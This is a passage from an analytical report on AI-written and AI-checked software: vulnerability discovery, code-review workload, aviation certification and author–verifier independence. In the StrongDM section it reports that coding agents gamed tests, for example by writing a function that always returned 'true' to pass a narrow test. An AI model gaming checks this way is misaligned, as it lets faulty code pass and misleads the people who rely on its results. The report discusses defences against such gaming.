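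A more hopeful reading is that a new kind of check now finds these faults with little effort, so software can become much cleaner than it has ever been. Mozilla leans this way and plans to have models scan each change as it enters the code, which should catch new faults before release. Both readings fit the discoveries so far, but they lead to different expectations about how many faults are left, and theory does not settle that. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) approaches the question through the mathematics of computation, including whether vulnerabilities could be dense in the mathematical sense.

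Repeated scans of the same code would be better evidence. If the stock of faults is small and the scans are thorough, each scan should find fewer than the last. In May, Mozilla said there were still faults to find. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had found 81 more. That is fewer than the earlier 271, but the two searches may have covered different parts of the browser with different amounts of effort.

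The release notes do not show a clear decline either. On 30 September, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (Antipov, 2026) reported 76 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Four weeks later, *Firefox 159 scroll-driven animations and 167 security fixes* (News Wire, 2026) counted 167 fixes in a single release. Such counts are hard to compare with earlier ones because, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026), Firefox has released new versions more often since September, and Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each memory error its own staff find instead of grouping them. The newsletter warns that the number of notices is not a reliable measure of security.

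Anthropic's list has been growing faster. By Garrity's figures, the total was 26,153 around the end of August, about 3,100 more than in May, and it then rose by 11,800 in roughly two months. But Anthropic had newer models by then and may have scanned more projects, so the faster growth does not show that a second scan of one project finds as much as the first.

A decline in the number of faults found could also reflect the limits of the tool. Someone who ran Opus 4.6 on Firefox until it found nothing more might have concluded that the browser had few faults left, when Mythos Preview might still have found hundreds. The three checks described earlier gave the same false assurance because they shared a blind spot.

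A better test would be to run two models on the same unrepaired version and compare their lists. If each finds 200 faults and 100 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 200 × 200 / 100 = 400. If only ten appear on both, it is 4,000. The method assumes the two searches are independent. If the models find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low, but a large estimate would still be informative. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Garrity found 18 faults on Anthropic's list that the projects had repaired before Anthropic reported them. So different searchers find some of the same faults, but 18 cases are too few to estimate a total.

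These bugs may rarely have affected ordinary Firefox users, since hardly anyone opens a page with a table of more than 65,535 rows by accident. Years of use are good evidence of how software handles the inputs people normally produce, but attackers deliberately choose other ones. A high count of vulnerabilities therefore matters most for programs that handle files or messages from strangers, and less for programs like a payroll calculation on a company's own data. A payroll program can also have undiscovered faults, but they would mostly be wrong answers, which these searches were poor at finding.

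Some protections work even when individual faults go unfound. Researchers had earlier escaped Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines code from web pages, by altering some shared objects in the browser's privileged part. Mozilla responded by making those objects unchangeable instead of fixing each case. Its logs from 2026 show that the models' many attempts to escape this way failed.

### Repairs take longer than discoveries

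Projects had repaired 6% of the reported vulnerabilities by May and 12% by November. That is about 100 repairs a month, and at that pace, clearing the 4,458 reports still open in November would take nearly four years. This estimate is rough because some open reports are false alarms and some projects make repairs without announcing them. But the pace had hardly changed since the summer. Garrity's figures show 421 repairs at about the end of August, and there were 208 more by 2 November. The security firm Trail of Bits runs a similar programme with somewhat better results. Its *Issues found* lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 projects, of which 1,357 had been confirmed and 466 had repairs merged.

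For each report, somebody has to reproduce the fault, check that it is new, judge how serious it is, write a repair, and test that the repair does not break anything else. Anthropic says a serious fault takes two weeks to repair on average, and that some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. These maintainers were already receiving many poor reports that other people had generated with AI.

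Mozilla had more than 100 people working on its repairs. It asks models to draft them, but Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead told TechCrunch that the drafts usually could not be used unchanged. TechCrunch's *How Anthropic's Mythos has rewritten Firefox's approach to cybersecurity* reports that one engineer wrote the repair for each of these bugs and another reviewed it. By November, security repairs took up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. The report adds that a record 429 vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome browser were repaired in June.

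Delaying a patch is also risky, because a published fix shows attackers where the bug was. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that a freely available model could turn such fixes into attacks before users had received the update. So companies have good reason to install patches quickly, which leaves less time to test them.

A series of large outages in November 2026 drew attention to this risk. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes one that took down a classified network at the US National Security Agency on 17 November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked it to hurried patching. He said that systems had failed to restart after the agency patched flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped to find those flaws the month before. The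 agency itself mentioned only routine maintenance. Patching PHP also caused some smaller outages and delays elsewhere.

The other outages appear to have had ordinary software causes. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Apple blamed an internal update, and neither the companies nor the government saw any link between the incidents. Microsoft said AI played no part in its outage, which interrupted email around the world on 11 November. It attributed the outage partly to a hidden defect in a network repair it had begun installing in the summer, so the defect had been in use for months before it caused a failure anyone noticed.

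## Human code review before and after coding agents

In most professional projects, a colleague has to approve a repair or a new feature before it becomes part of the program. This review is much lighter than Fagan's inspections. Usually one person reads the change when they have time, comments on it, and approves it once the author has dealt with the comments.

### What reviewers did before agents

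For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird asked developers and managers at Microsoft why they reviewed code. The most common answer was to find defects. But of the 570 review comments the researchers sorted by subject, only about one in seven concerned a defect. Twice as many suggested improvements to code that already worked, such as making it easier to read. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code through the team, which is useful but does not make a particular change correct.

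*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change altered 24 lines, most changes had a single reviewer, and the median review took less than four hours from start to finish. A person can understand 24 lines properly in that time, even between other tasks.

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) compared the parts of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They estimated that parts where many changes had skipped review had up to two additional defects after release, and parts where reviewers had hardly taken part in the discussion had up to five.

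These are correlations, and review may not be the cause. A team in a hurry may skip reviews and also write worse code, in which case the defects would have appeared even if somebody had read the changes. Teams also tend to review their most delicate code most carefully, which can make review look less useful than it is. McIntosh and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the size and complexity of each part, but adjusting for haste would require a way to measure it. An experiment would have to choose at random which changes go unreviewed, and few companies would agree to that.

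### More code, and more complicated code

Projects adopted coding agents at different times, which gives researchers a better way to tell whether the agents caused a change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It compares how these projects changed after adoption with how 1,380 similar projects without Cursor changed over the same months. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in similar ways without Cursor, and their similar trends before adoption support this assumption.

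In the first month, the Cursor projects added 281% more lines of code than expected, or nearly four times as many. After two months the gain had disappeared. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%, and both of these increases lasted. Most of the extra warnings came from having more code, but the code was still about 9% more complex than in projects that had grown at the same rate without Cursor. Reviewers therefore had more code to read, and it was harder to follow.

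He and colleagues counted warnings rather than bugs, and a warning can be a false alarm. They suspect that many developers tried the tool, became frustrated and used it less, which would explain the short burst of output better than the added complexity does. Many of the projects were also tiny. Half had three contributors or fewer, and a quarter had received at most one pull request in their history, so they probably had little formal review to overload. The agents of 2024 and early 2025 were far weaker than those of late 2026.

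### Longer reviews in companies

Chen and Stratton's data come from firms that have reviewers. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises their November update, which covers 655 firms up to August 2026. After a firm adopted agents, its developers wrote 44% more lines and opened 36% more pull requests, but completed only about 14% more tasks, and even that increase could be due to chance. Pull requests waited 60% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 59% longer. Reviewers wrote 39% more comments on each pull request, which, with the increase in pull requests, comes to nearly 90% more comments in total.

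Larger pull requests do not seem to be the reason. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that pull request size stayed flat while requests for changes nearly doubled. This suggests the drafts were worse. But some firms had tightened their approval rules after outages, which would also slow reviews. An engineer at one company told Chen and Stratton that a senior colleague now has to approve all AI-generated code.

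Two days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams facing this much code approve it without really reading it, but withdrew the claim after seeing the data. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so reviewers may well have caught the additional faults. But firms that pay for detailed statistics on their engineering are probably more disciplined than average, and the study did not count outages. Some faults, like those Patel and colleagues collected, also take months to discover.

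Hiring would not quickly reduce the reviewers' workload, because new employees need time to learn the code, and in 83% of reviews the reviewer already knew it. One junior engineer in the study had to wait for a senior colleague, the only person allowed to approve changes, who could look at them about once a week.

Data from companies that sell tools to engineering teams show worse results. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers on the company's own analytics platform. Median review time rose fivefold, bugs per developer rose by 54%, and developers merged 31% more pull requests without any review. If the last figure is a count, and the total number of pull requests also grew by about a third, the share merged without review hardly changed.

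Faros also reports that the average pull request grew by 51% and had 28% more bugs. If size is measured in lines, bugs per line fell by about 15%. Users still meet more bugs because there is much more code. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by DORA, a Google research programme, found that organisations using more AI delivered software faster but less stably. This was a correlation, so AI may not have caused the instability.

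How carefully reviewers read depends on how much they have to read. Shen and colleagues cite older telemetry, also from Faros, on more than 10,000 developers, in which the time spent on each review rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* adds that the pull requests became 154% larger, so reviewers spent about a quarter less time per line. In Chen and Stratton's firms, where pull requests stayed the same size, reviewers spent more time per line. But all these times probably come from timestamps and include hours when the reviewer was doing something else.

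### What happens to agents' pull requests

He and colleagues cite a study by Watanabe and others in which projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. Maintainers judged the SWE-bench patches much more harshly, but those came straight from the agents. Developers who submit pull requests choose which of their agent's changes to include, can correct them first, and can respond to the reviewer's objections.

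A high merge rate alone doesn't show whether the code is good or the reviewers are lenient. Reviewers may have little time to be strict. Shen and colleagues mention a developer who used an agent to submit as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years without one, about 365 times the old rate.

Much of the additional code never reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of AI coding tool, including agents that work unattended, produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases.

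Demirer and colleagues conclude from an economic model that human tasks such as review limit the rest of the work, but they did not measure review time. Another possibility is that people use agents for many experiments they never meant to publish. Demirer and colleagues found, for example, more new apps in the large app stores but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release.

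### Whether reviewers rely too much on the AI

Reviewers who know that a change has passed its tests, or that an AI reviewer has approved it, have a reason to read it less closely. That may be sensible if the earlier check is good, but they then tend to miss what it missed. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano et al., 2024) gives some support for this. In its experiment, 29 professional developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from an AI-written review. When they had the AI's review, they concentrated on the places it mentioned and searched less elsewhere. They reported additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

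In that experiment, the AI pointed out problems. An approval with no comments doesn't show reviewers where to look, so it could make them relax more or leave them to search as they normally would. Passing tests could also have either effect. The SWE-bench maintainers remained critical of patches that had passed, but they knew researchers were studying their verdicts.

Developers who submit code can also become less careful. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), which is also AI-generated, describes a survey by Newman, Bird and colleagues of 2,590 developers at a large multinational company. Developers thought AI review made their own reviews faster and better, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with pull requests. One reason was that some developers no longer read their agent's code before submitting it.

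If a developer submits an agent's code without reading it, the reviewer is the first person to see it instead of the second. When the developer and the reviewer each find half the faults, and their misses are unrelated, a quarter of the faults get past both. When only the reviewer reads the code, half get through. A team can therefore double its undetected faults without changing its official review process.

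Many developers know they understand AI-written code less well than human-written code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Nearly half (47%) said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote, and 14% consistently applied clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

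### Lines to read and hours to read them

Careful reading is slow. Basili and Selby's participants got through at most about 120 lines an hour. SmartBear, which sells a review tool, advises reviewers to stay below 500 lines an hour, based on a study at Cisco.

If each member of a team writes 100 lines a day and reviews the same amount of a colleague's work at 200 lines an hour, reviewing takes half an hour a day. If output rises by 44%, as in Chen and Stratton's firms, reviewing takes 43 minutes, which is inconvenient but feasible. If it rises 17.3-fold, as among Demirer and colleagues' heaviest adopters, reviewing takes more than eight and a half hours. Even at 500 lines an hour, it would take about three and a half hours a day.

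The two growth figures differ so much partly because the lower one averages over whole firms, including people who hardly use agents. The higher one comes mainly from public projects, and some of the lines it counts may be data or automatically generated files that nobody needs to read. So careful human review of every change still looks feasible in the average firm, but not for the people who use agents most. If the rest of the industry comes to work as they do, such review will stop being feasible in the average firm too.

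There is strong economic pressure to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, as Woodruff describes it, software output grows by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace and by 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding. A manager can speed up review with smaller changes and better tests, or by letting one model approve what another wrote. Both approaches shorten the measured approval time, and the difference between them may show only months later.

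### Reading only the risky changes

The usual reply to the capacity argument is that people should read only the changes most likely to do harm. Researchers have long tried to predict which changes introduce defects, using features such as the number of lines and files a change touches and its author's experience. Kamei and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, made such predictions for 11 open-source and commercial projects. A team that followed them would have inspected 35% of the changes that introduced defects, using 20% of the effort needed to inspect every change.

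Reading only the riskiest fifth of changes is better than reading a random fifth, but it leaves most of the faulty changes unread. If 100 changes are faulty, a reviewer who notices half of the faults in what they read will catch 50 by reading every change, 17 or 18 by reading the riskiest fifth, and 10 by reading a random fifth.

An AI reviewer could read the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort rejected 55% of the wrong Django patches, and at that rate it would catch about 36 of the 65 faulty changes that nobody had read. Together, people and the AI would catch about 53, slightly more than people would catch by reading everything. This is only an illustration, because the human and AI rates come from different kinds of faults. It also assumes that the AI reviewer doesn't overlook the same faults as the author. If it could not detect half of the 65 faults and caught 55% of the others, the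 total would fall to about 35.

Predictions based on human programmers may also work less well for agents. The formula uses a programmer's years of experience with a project, which an agent doesn't have, and an agent's typical mistakes can change whenever a new model replaces it. A team would need to keep checking the predictions against recent faults, including some from changes rated as safe. It will find few faults in those changes unless somebody reads a sample of them.

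Teams can also choose which changes to review by how much damage a fault could do. For example, a person could always read changes to payments, passwords or anything that deletes data. Teams then don't have to predict where the faults are, and the people who run a system usually know which parts could do the most damage. But they can be wrong about that too, and hardly anyone would have counted the Firefox code with the HTML table fault among those parts.

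## The service record of safety-critical software built without proofs

Airliners provide the best evidence that software can deserve trust without proofs. Regulators have approved most critical airliner software based on tests, reviews and records of how companies developed it, and very little of it has gone badly wrong.

### What the record covers

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reports that nobody had ascribed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, claim more narrowly that no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software developed to the industry's guidelines failed to meet its requirements. The fleet had by then grown to 27,012 commercial jets.

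These claims leave out failures that the aircraft survived, and test flights such as the one that destroyed an Airbus A330 in 1994. *A small taste of what we're up against* (Daniels, 2018) mentions that Daniels had listed 15 incidents involving software by 2011. In one, an acceleration sensor on a Boeing 777 failed in 2001, but the software did not store the failure in permanent memory, so nobody replaced the sensor. When another sensor failed in 2005, the software went back to using the first, and the aircraft suddenly pitched up. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

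In 2008 an Airbus A330 dived, seriously injuring people on board, because an algorithm mishandled brief false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. Such readings had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, so test flights would almost certainly not have produced one.

According to Rushby, essentially all known failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. Daniels says only that this is true of most incidents. Both rely on public accident reports, because companies do not publish their internal fault data.

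The record is strong, as a rough calculation shows. One derivation of the usual one-in-a-billion-hours target assumes that an aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year and has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it. At that rate of flying, 25,000 jets fly 750 million hours in ten years. By the 3/n rule, a decade without a crash due to a coding error puts the rate of such crashes below one in 250 million hours for the aircraft as a whole, or one in 25 billion for the average failure condition. But this is an average over many programs, most of them long in service, so it is weak evidence about a new one. The programs behind the upsets had flown far less than a billion hours, so Rushby thinks recent software may fail once in ten million hours or more often. The upsets did not destroy the aircraft, perhaps partly because of protection from outside the software.

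### What the strictest level demands

The guidelines, called DO-178, sort software into five levels by the harm a failure could do. Flight controls are at Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, and in-flight entertainment is at Level E, where a failure would not affect safety. DO-178B, the 1992 version, has 66 objectives, such as reviewing the requirements and testing the code. All 66 apply at Level A, 65 at Level B, 57 at Level C and 28 at Level D. DO-178C replaced it about twenty years later and changed its core very little.

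Developers have to trace every line of code to a requirement and test every requirement, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains. The evidence also has to pass review by someone other than the person who produced it, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) notes that higher levels require more independence.

The objective that only Level A adds is a measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Take the spoilers, panels that rise from the wings after landing to help the aircraft brake. Suppose, as a simplification, that they may deploy only if the pilot has armed them and the main wheels on both sides carry weight:

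```
deploy = armed && left && right;
```

| Armed | Weight on left wheels | Weight on right wheels | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | yes | no | no |

The first two tests produce both possible results, which is enough for full branch coverage. MC/DC also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself. The last three tests do this because each differs from the first in only one condition. Four tests are therefore enough here, although there are eight possible combinations. A similar decision with 20 conditions would need 21 tests, while testing every combination would take more than a million.

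If a programmer wrote `left || right` ("or") by mistake, the first two tests would still pass. But a tester has to set `right` to false to show that `left` can change the faulty line's result. When `left` is true, the spoilers then deploy with weight on the left side only, which violates the requirement.

Rushby points out that MC/DC makes testing thorough and also helps reveal missing detail in the requirements and code that nobody asked for. Testers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. Any code they cannot reach this way may do something the requirements don't call for. An AI model that reads the code and writes tests to cover it would produce the same coverage figure without revealing either problem.

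It is unclear how much Level A's extra work achieves. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, cites an analysis of software for a military transport aircraft that found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Levels A and B. That analysis used automatic code checkers, which would not detect every kind of fault that MC/DC testing can.

### Correct code for the wrong requirement

In the table's third row, the aircraft has weight on only one side and the spoilers stay down. Something similar happened in Warsaw in 1993, when an Airbus A320 landed in a strong crosswind. The software required weight on both sides, which delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust by nine seconds and contributed to the aircraft running off the end of the runway. This requirement was meant to stop them from deploying in flight, and the software would have passed a test based on it.

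The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A system called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Daniels and Tudor explain that the software met its requirements, but those requirements led it to apply full nose-down trim after the sensor had failed. The software would have passed thorough tests against those requirements, and it could have been proved to meet them. The mistake was in the engineers' assumptions about what happens when a sensor fails and how pilots respond.

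These crashes therefore count against the safety of software-controlled aircraft, but not against the narrow claim about coding errors. Peter Ladkin, in the same mailing-list discussion as Daniels, notes that some people call any dangerous software behavior a software fault, whatever the requirements say. By that definition, the 737 MAX ended the good record. The distinction affects what people should check when AI writes the code, because a team that hands coding to agents without changing how it writes requirements leaves the main known cause of accidents in place.

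### Different computers and identical ones

Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft have primary and secondary flight control computers, with different hardware and separately written software, and either kind can control the aircraft. PolicyRisk's *FAA Mandates Airbus A350 Flight Control Upgrades* (2025) summarises an order that requires new software for both kinds on the A350, with a separate version number for each, though the two may not have had the same fault. Separate software does not help if both versions follow the same bad algorithm. Airbus had written the requirements for the A330's primary computers in a formal specification language, but those requirements did not allow for the false readings of 2008.

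The first Ariane 5 rocket had two identical navigation computers, one backing up the other. Their software came from the smaller Ariane 4. In June 1996 the new rocket's higher horizontal speed produced a number too large for the 16 bits the program gave it. The backup failed first, and the primary failed a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. Identical computers protect against a broken chip, but both will fail on an input their program cannot handle. As with the midpoint function, the fault had been harmless until the operational profile changed.

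Regulators disagree about whether aircraft need different software versions. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it would not rely on a good development process alone to rule out a shared error that disables all flight controls. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) disagreed, and the two were still trying to agree in 2022. Daniels and Tudor think EASA's position is weakly supported because it relies on a draft that was never issued and a withdrawn position paper. The accident record does not settle the matter. Boeing chose not to use separate software versions on the 777, and neither approach has led to a known crash from a coding error.

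Thomas wants more research before anyone claims that several AI-written versions are good enough for safety-critical systems.

### Why the record is so good

Daniels complains that after 22 years there was still no public experiment on whether DO-178B works. He proposes an experiment in which teams verify existing software, such as OpenSSL, at different levels and count the faults they find for the effort spent.

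One argument in favour of the DO-178 process is that coding errors cause a much higher proportion of incidents in ordinary software than in aircraft software. Pilots' skill can explain why few failures end in crashes, but not why so few of the known upsets came from coding errors. Something must remove those errors before flight, and DO-178's tests and reviews are an obvious candidate. Another candidate is the huge amount of testing of the complete aircraft, for which developers claim no credit under DO-178B.

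Rushby suggests several other reasons for the record. Investigators study every accident and incident, and their findings influence later standards. Passenger aircraft are much alike, and major changes come only every 10 or 20 years, so those findings still apply to the next model. The few companies that build these systems have long experience and a strong safety culture. The FAA also delegates much of the checking to approved engineers who work for the companies and know the systems well. The rules alone don't seem to be enough, since similar schemes have not always worked elsewhere. The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) found that software certification had a mixed record and that some schemes were largely ineffective.

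The design of older aircraft also helped. Each major function had its own computer, so a faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not corrupt that system's program. Newer aircraft run many functions on shared computers, and the amount of flight software has doubled about every two years.

Pilots have also saved aircraft from failures, as happened on the 777, and Daniels worries that airlines have depended on this more than they realise. These conditions were all present together for decades, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much each one contributed.

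### What remains when AI writes and checks the code

Pilots can still take over from a failing program, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Engineers can keep critical functions on separate computers if they are willing to pay for them. Investigators will keep learning from accidents, although their findings will be less useful if the models that write the code change every few months.

Company experience is harder to carry over. Rushby worried that outsourcing sent work to firms that lacked a safety culture or an unwritten understanding of the aircraft. An AI model's training data includes a great deal of general information about aviation, but it may not include the reason one company stopped trusting a particular sensor twenty years ago. Companies could write down more of this experience, which would also help human newcomers.

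The process is the easiest part to imitate, because a model can quickly produce plans, trace tables and review records for every objective. Writing these documents made people think about the requirements, and they sometimes noticed a problem. A generated document may contain the same words without anyone having done that thinking. Engineers are already using AI for some of this work. Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) describes an engineer who develops software with an AI assistant, though aircraft makers also write much software that doesn't run on aircraft. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) presents a system in which language models write the requirements. If a model also writes the code and tests from those requirements, the code may pass its tests even when a requirement is wrong.

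### Independence between two models

IEEE 1012, a general standard for software verification, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that two companies can satisfy all three and still share blind spots if both use the same AI model. He proposes measuring independence for each pair of author and checker by dividing the share of the author's faults that the checker misses by the share of other faults that it misses. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence, while a checker that misses 30% of the author's faults and 10% of the others has a ratio of 3. A high ratio could also mean that the author's faults are harder to find, so a fair measurement would need an unrelated checker for comparison.

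*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts the standard's three kinds of independence to AI agents. The verifier should not see the author's conversation or reasoning. The author's software should not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier should gain nothing from the author's success. The verifier should also keep its tests secret and give the author only examples of failures.

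Sion and April tested part of this with 46 planted faults in three small Python services. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service and its tests, which detected 85% of the faults. A fresh copy of Sonnet wrote some tests from the specification and more after seeing the code, and its tests detected 95%. Tests that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote in the same way detected 85%. The test software could not run some of the tests from these two verifiers, but including them later hardly changed the results.

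A fresh start therefore helped and a different company's model did not, though GPT-5.5 may just have been worse at the task. More importantly, Sonnet's own programs contained no known faults in any of the 15 runs. All the faults came from the researchers or other models, so the experiment measured only the denominator of Ghanem's ratio and could not show whether Sonnet overlooks its own mistakes.

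The verifiers also raised false alarms. If one failed test had been enough to stop a release, the fresh copy of Sonnet would have blocked correct programs in 8 of the 15 runs, even with all its tests working. Sion and April therefore want a person to see the evidence and decide.

### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

Most of the new aviation rules on AI cover models that operate in an aircraft or help its crew, not models that write ordinary software. EASA published its first detailed proposal in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also published draft guidance on advanced automation, including operations with no person present, where nobody would be there to recover from a software failure as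 the 777's pilot did.

The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) set an interim policy for the agency's own staff and contractors. AIN (2025) reports that they may not cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. The policy does not stop manufacturers from using AI. *BWB and AI*, a blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions, says the FAA has no specific rule for AI-based aircraft design and would expect the results to meet existing safety requirements.

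In a paper presented to aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) said that an AI tool may not need qualification, meaning formal approval for its use, if something else fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA said, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. Compilers already have a similar status. Most are not qualified, which is one reason DO-178 requires so much testing of the finished program.

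A company could therefore let an AI model write flight software and have people and conventional tools verify it. If a second AI model did the verification, the company would need to show that the second model was either independent or reliable enough to qualify. EASA's paper does not say whether two models with similar training count as independent.

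## Reports from projects where nobody reads the code

Teams that write ordinary commercial software can decide how to check it, and some programmers have stopped reading the code their agents write. The best known is Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* persuaded many programmers that code should read like good prose. On 23 July 2026 Martin wrote on X that the only way to benefit from the agents' speed was not to read their code.

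### Constraints in place of reading

Martin required the agents' code to pass unit tests, acceptance tests written in structured plain language, mutation testing, coverage targets and other quality checks, and had "very high confidence" in the code that passed. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes his comparison with a compiler, which turns source code into machine code that programmers don't review either.

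By August Martin was describing the work as productive but hard. Goldsmith (2026), in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, outlines Martin's routine. He runs the program, and agents diagnose the problems, fix them, audit the fixes and repair whatever the audit finds. In September he wrote that the agents had improved so much that they no longer needed his constraints, or perhaps needed only very loose ones. He dropped the constraints but kept to his decision not to read the code. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, found Martin's posts frustratingly short of detail. The posts that Fowler and Seemann quote give no figures for faults or failures, so an outsider cannot tell whether Martin's confidence was justified in July or in September.

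The comparison with a compiler is weaker than it sounds. A compiler's input has an exact meaning, while a request in English can have several. Millions of people have also used the main compilers for decades, but the model that interprets a request may change every few months. Some programmers expect agents to go further and write low-level code directly. Fowler relays an exercise by Sam Ruby in which translating a web application into C increased it from about 60,000 tokens (the units in which models process text) to 4 million, leaving about 67 times as much text for anyone who later had to read it.

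Bouchery's *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code* (2026) describes a more specific method. An agent derives tests from the specification before any code exists, and Bouchery pushes it to include as many unusual cases as it can find. The agent then turns the tests into a script that queries the running application, so no model judges the results. Writing the tests first is sensible, since the models in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment detected more faults when they had not seen the faulty code. But if the specification leaves out a rule, the tests probably will too.

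Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, accepts unread code in only three cases: prototypes, programs for personal use, and cyberattacks, where other people bear the risk. Ewerlöf argues that a team has to understand software to be responsible for it, and cannot hand that understanding over to an AI. Martin has experienced defenders too. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), by a programmer who started in 1981, agrees with Martin but disagrees with those who call reading code a bad habit.

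### Scenarios kept away from the agents

A team at StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to companies' servers and databases, forbids people to write or review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how the team's three founding members began in July 2025. Their agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returned "true" to pass a narrow test.

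The team therefore switched to scenarios, each describing a complete task a user might carry out. It often stores them outside the code, where the agents cannot rewrite them. A model judges each attempt, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of attempts that would probably satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of six services its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and the login service Okta. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies and test failures that would be dangerous to test on the real services.

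Hiding the scenarios is a reasonable defense against gaming, but McCarthy says they also drive the agents' work. Like other hidden tests, they lose their value if the agents learn which ones failed. The copied services can also hide faults. Suppose the copy of Okta cuts off a dismissed employee's access immediately, while the real service takes a few minutes. A program that relies on the immediate cut-off will pass every scenario but leave a security gap in real use.

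Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no person looked at the code, the tests or the copies, which makes it hard to trace a failure to anyone responsible. It also reports that the team had working demonstrations within about three months. A small team can evidently build such a system quickly, though McCarthy recommends spending at least 1,000 dollars a day per engineer on AI use. His account includes no satisfaction score or record of failures among customers, so it helps little in estimating how reliable the products are.

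### Seemann on the grounds for confidence

Seemann regards software engineering as making falsifiable predictions about a program and checking them quickly. A test is such a prediction, and a team can run it without reading the code. On this view, Martin's confidence can be justified even though he doesn't know what the code looks like. The approach is weak where nobody thought to write a test, because part of the program's behaviour is then unspecified and the team may not notice.

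Seemann used to see agents checking other agents as an infinite regress, but he has become less sceptical, partly because people who work this way report good results. Those reports are themselves the evidence in question. Showing that an unread program is better than one that people wrote and reviewed would require counting the failures of both, and neither Martin's posts nor McCarthy's account includes such a count.

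Seemann also asks who is responsible when the program fails. He expects courts to look for a person who approved the release, whether a human or an AI wrote the code. He compares this to Denmark's approval of Tesla's self-driving system in June 2026, under which the person at the wheel remains responsible, and thinks people will gamble that nothing will go wrong. A developer who approves unread code takes a similar risk.

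### A C compiler for 20,000 dollars

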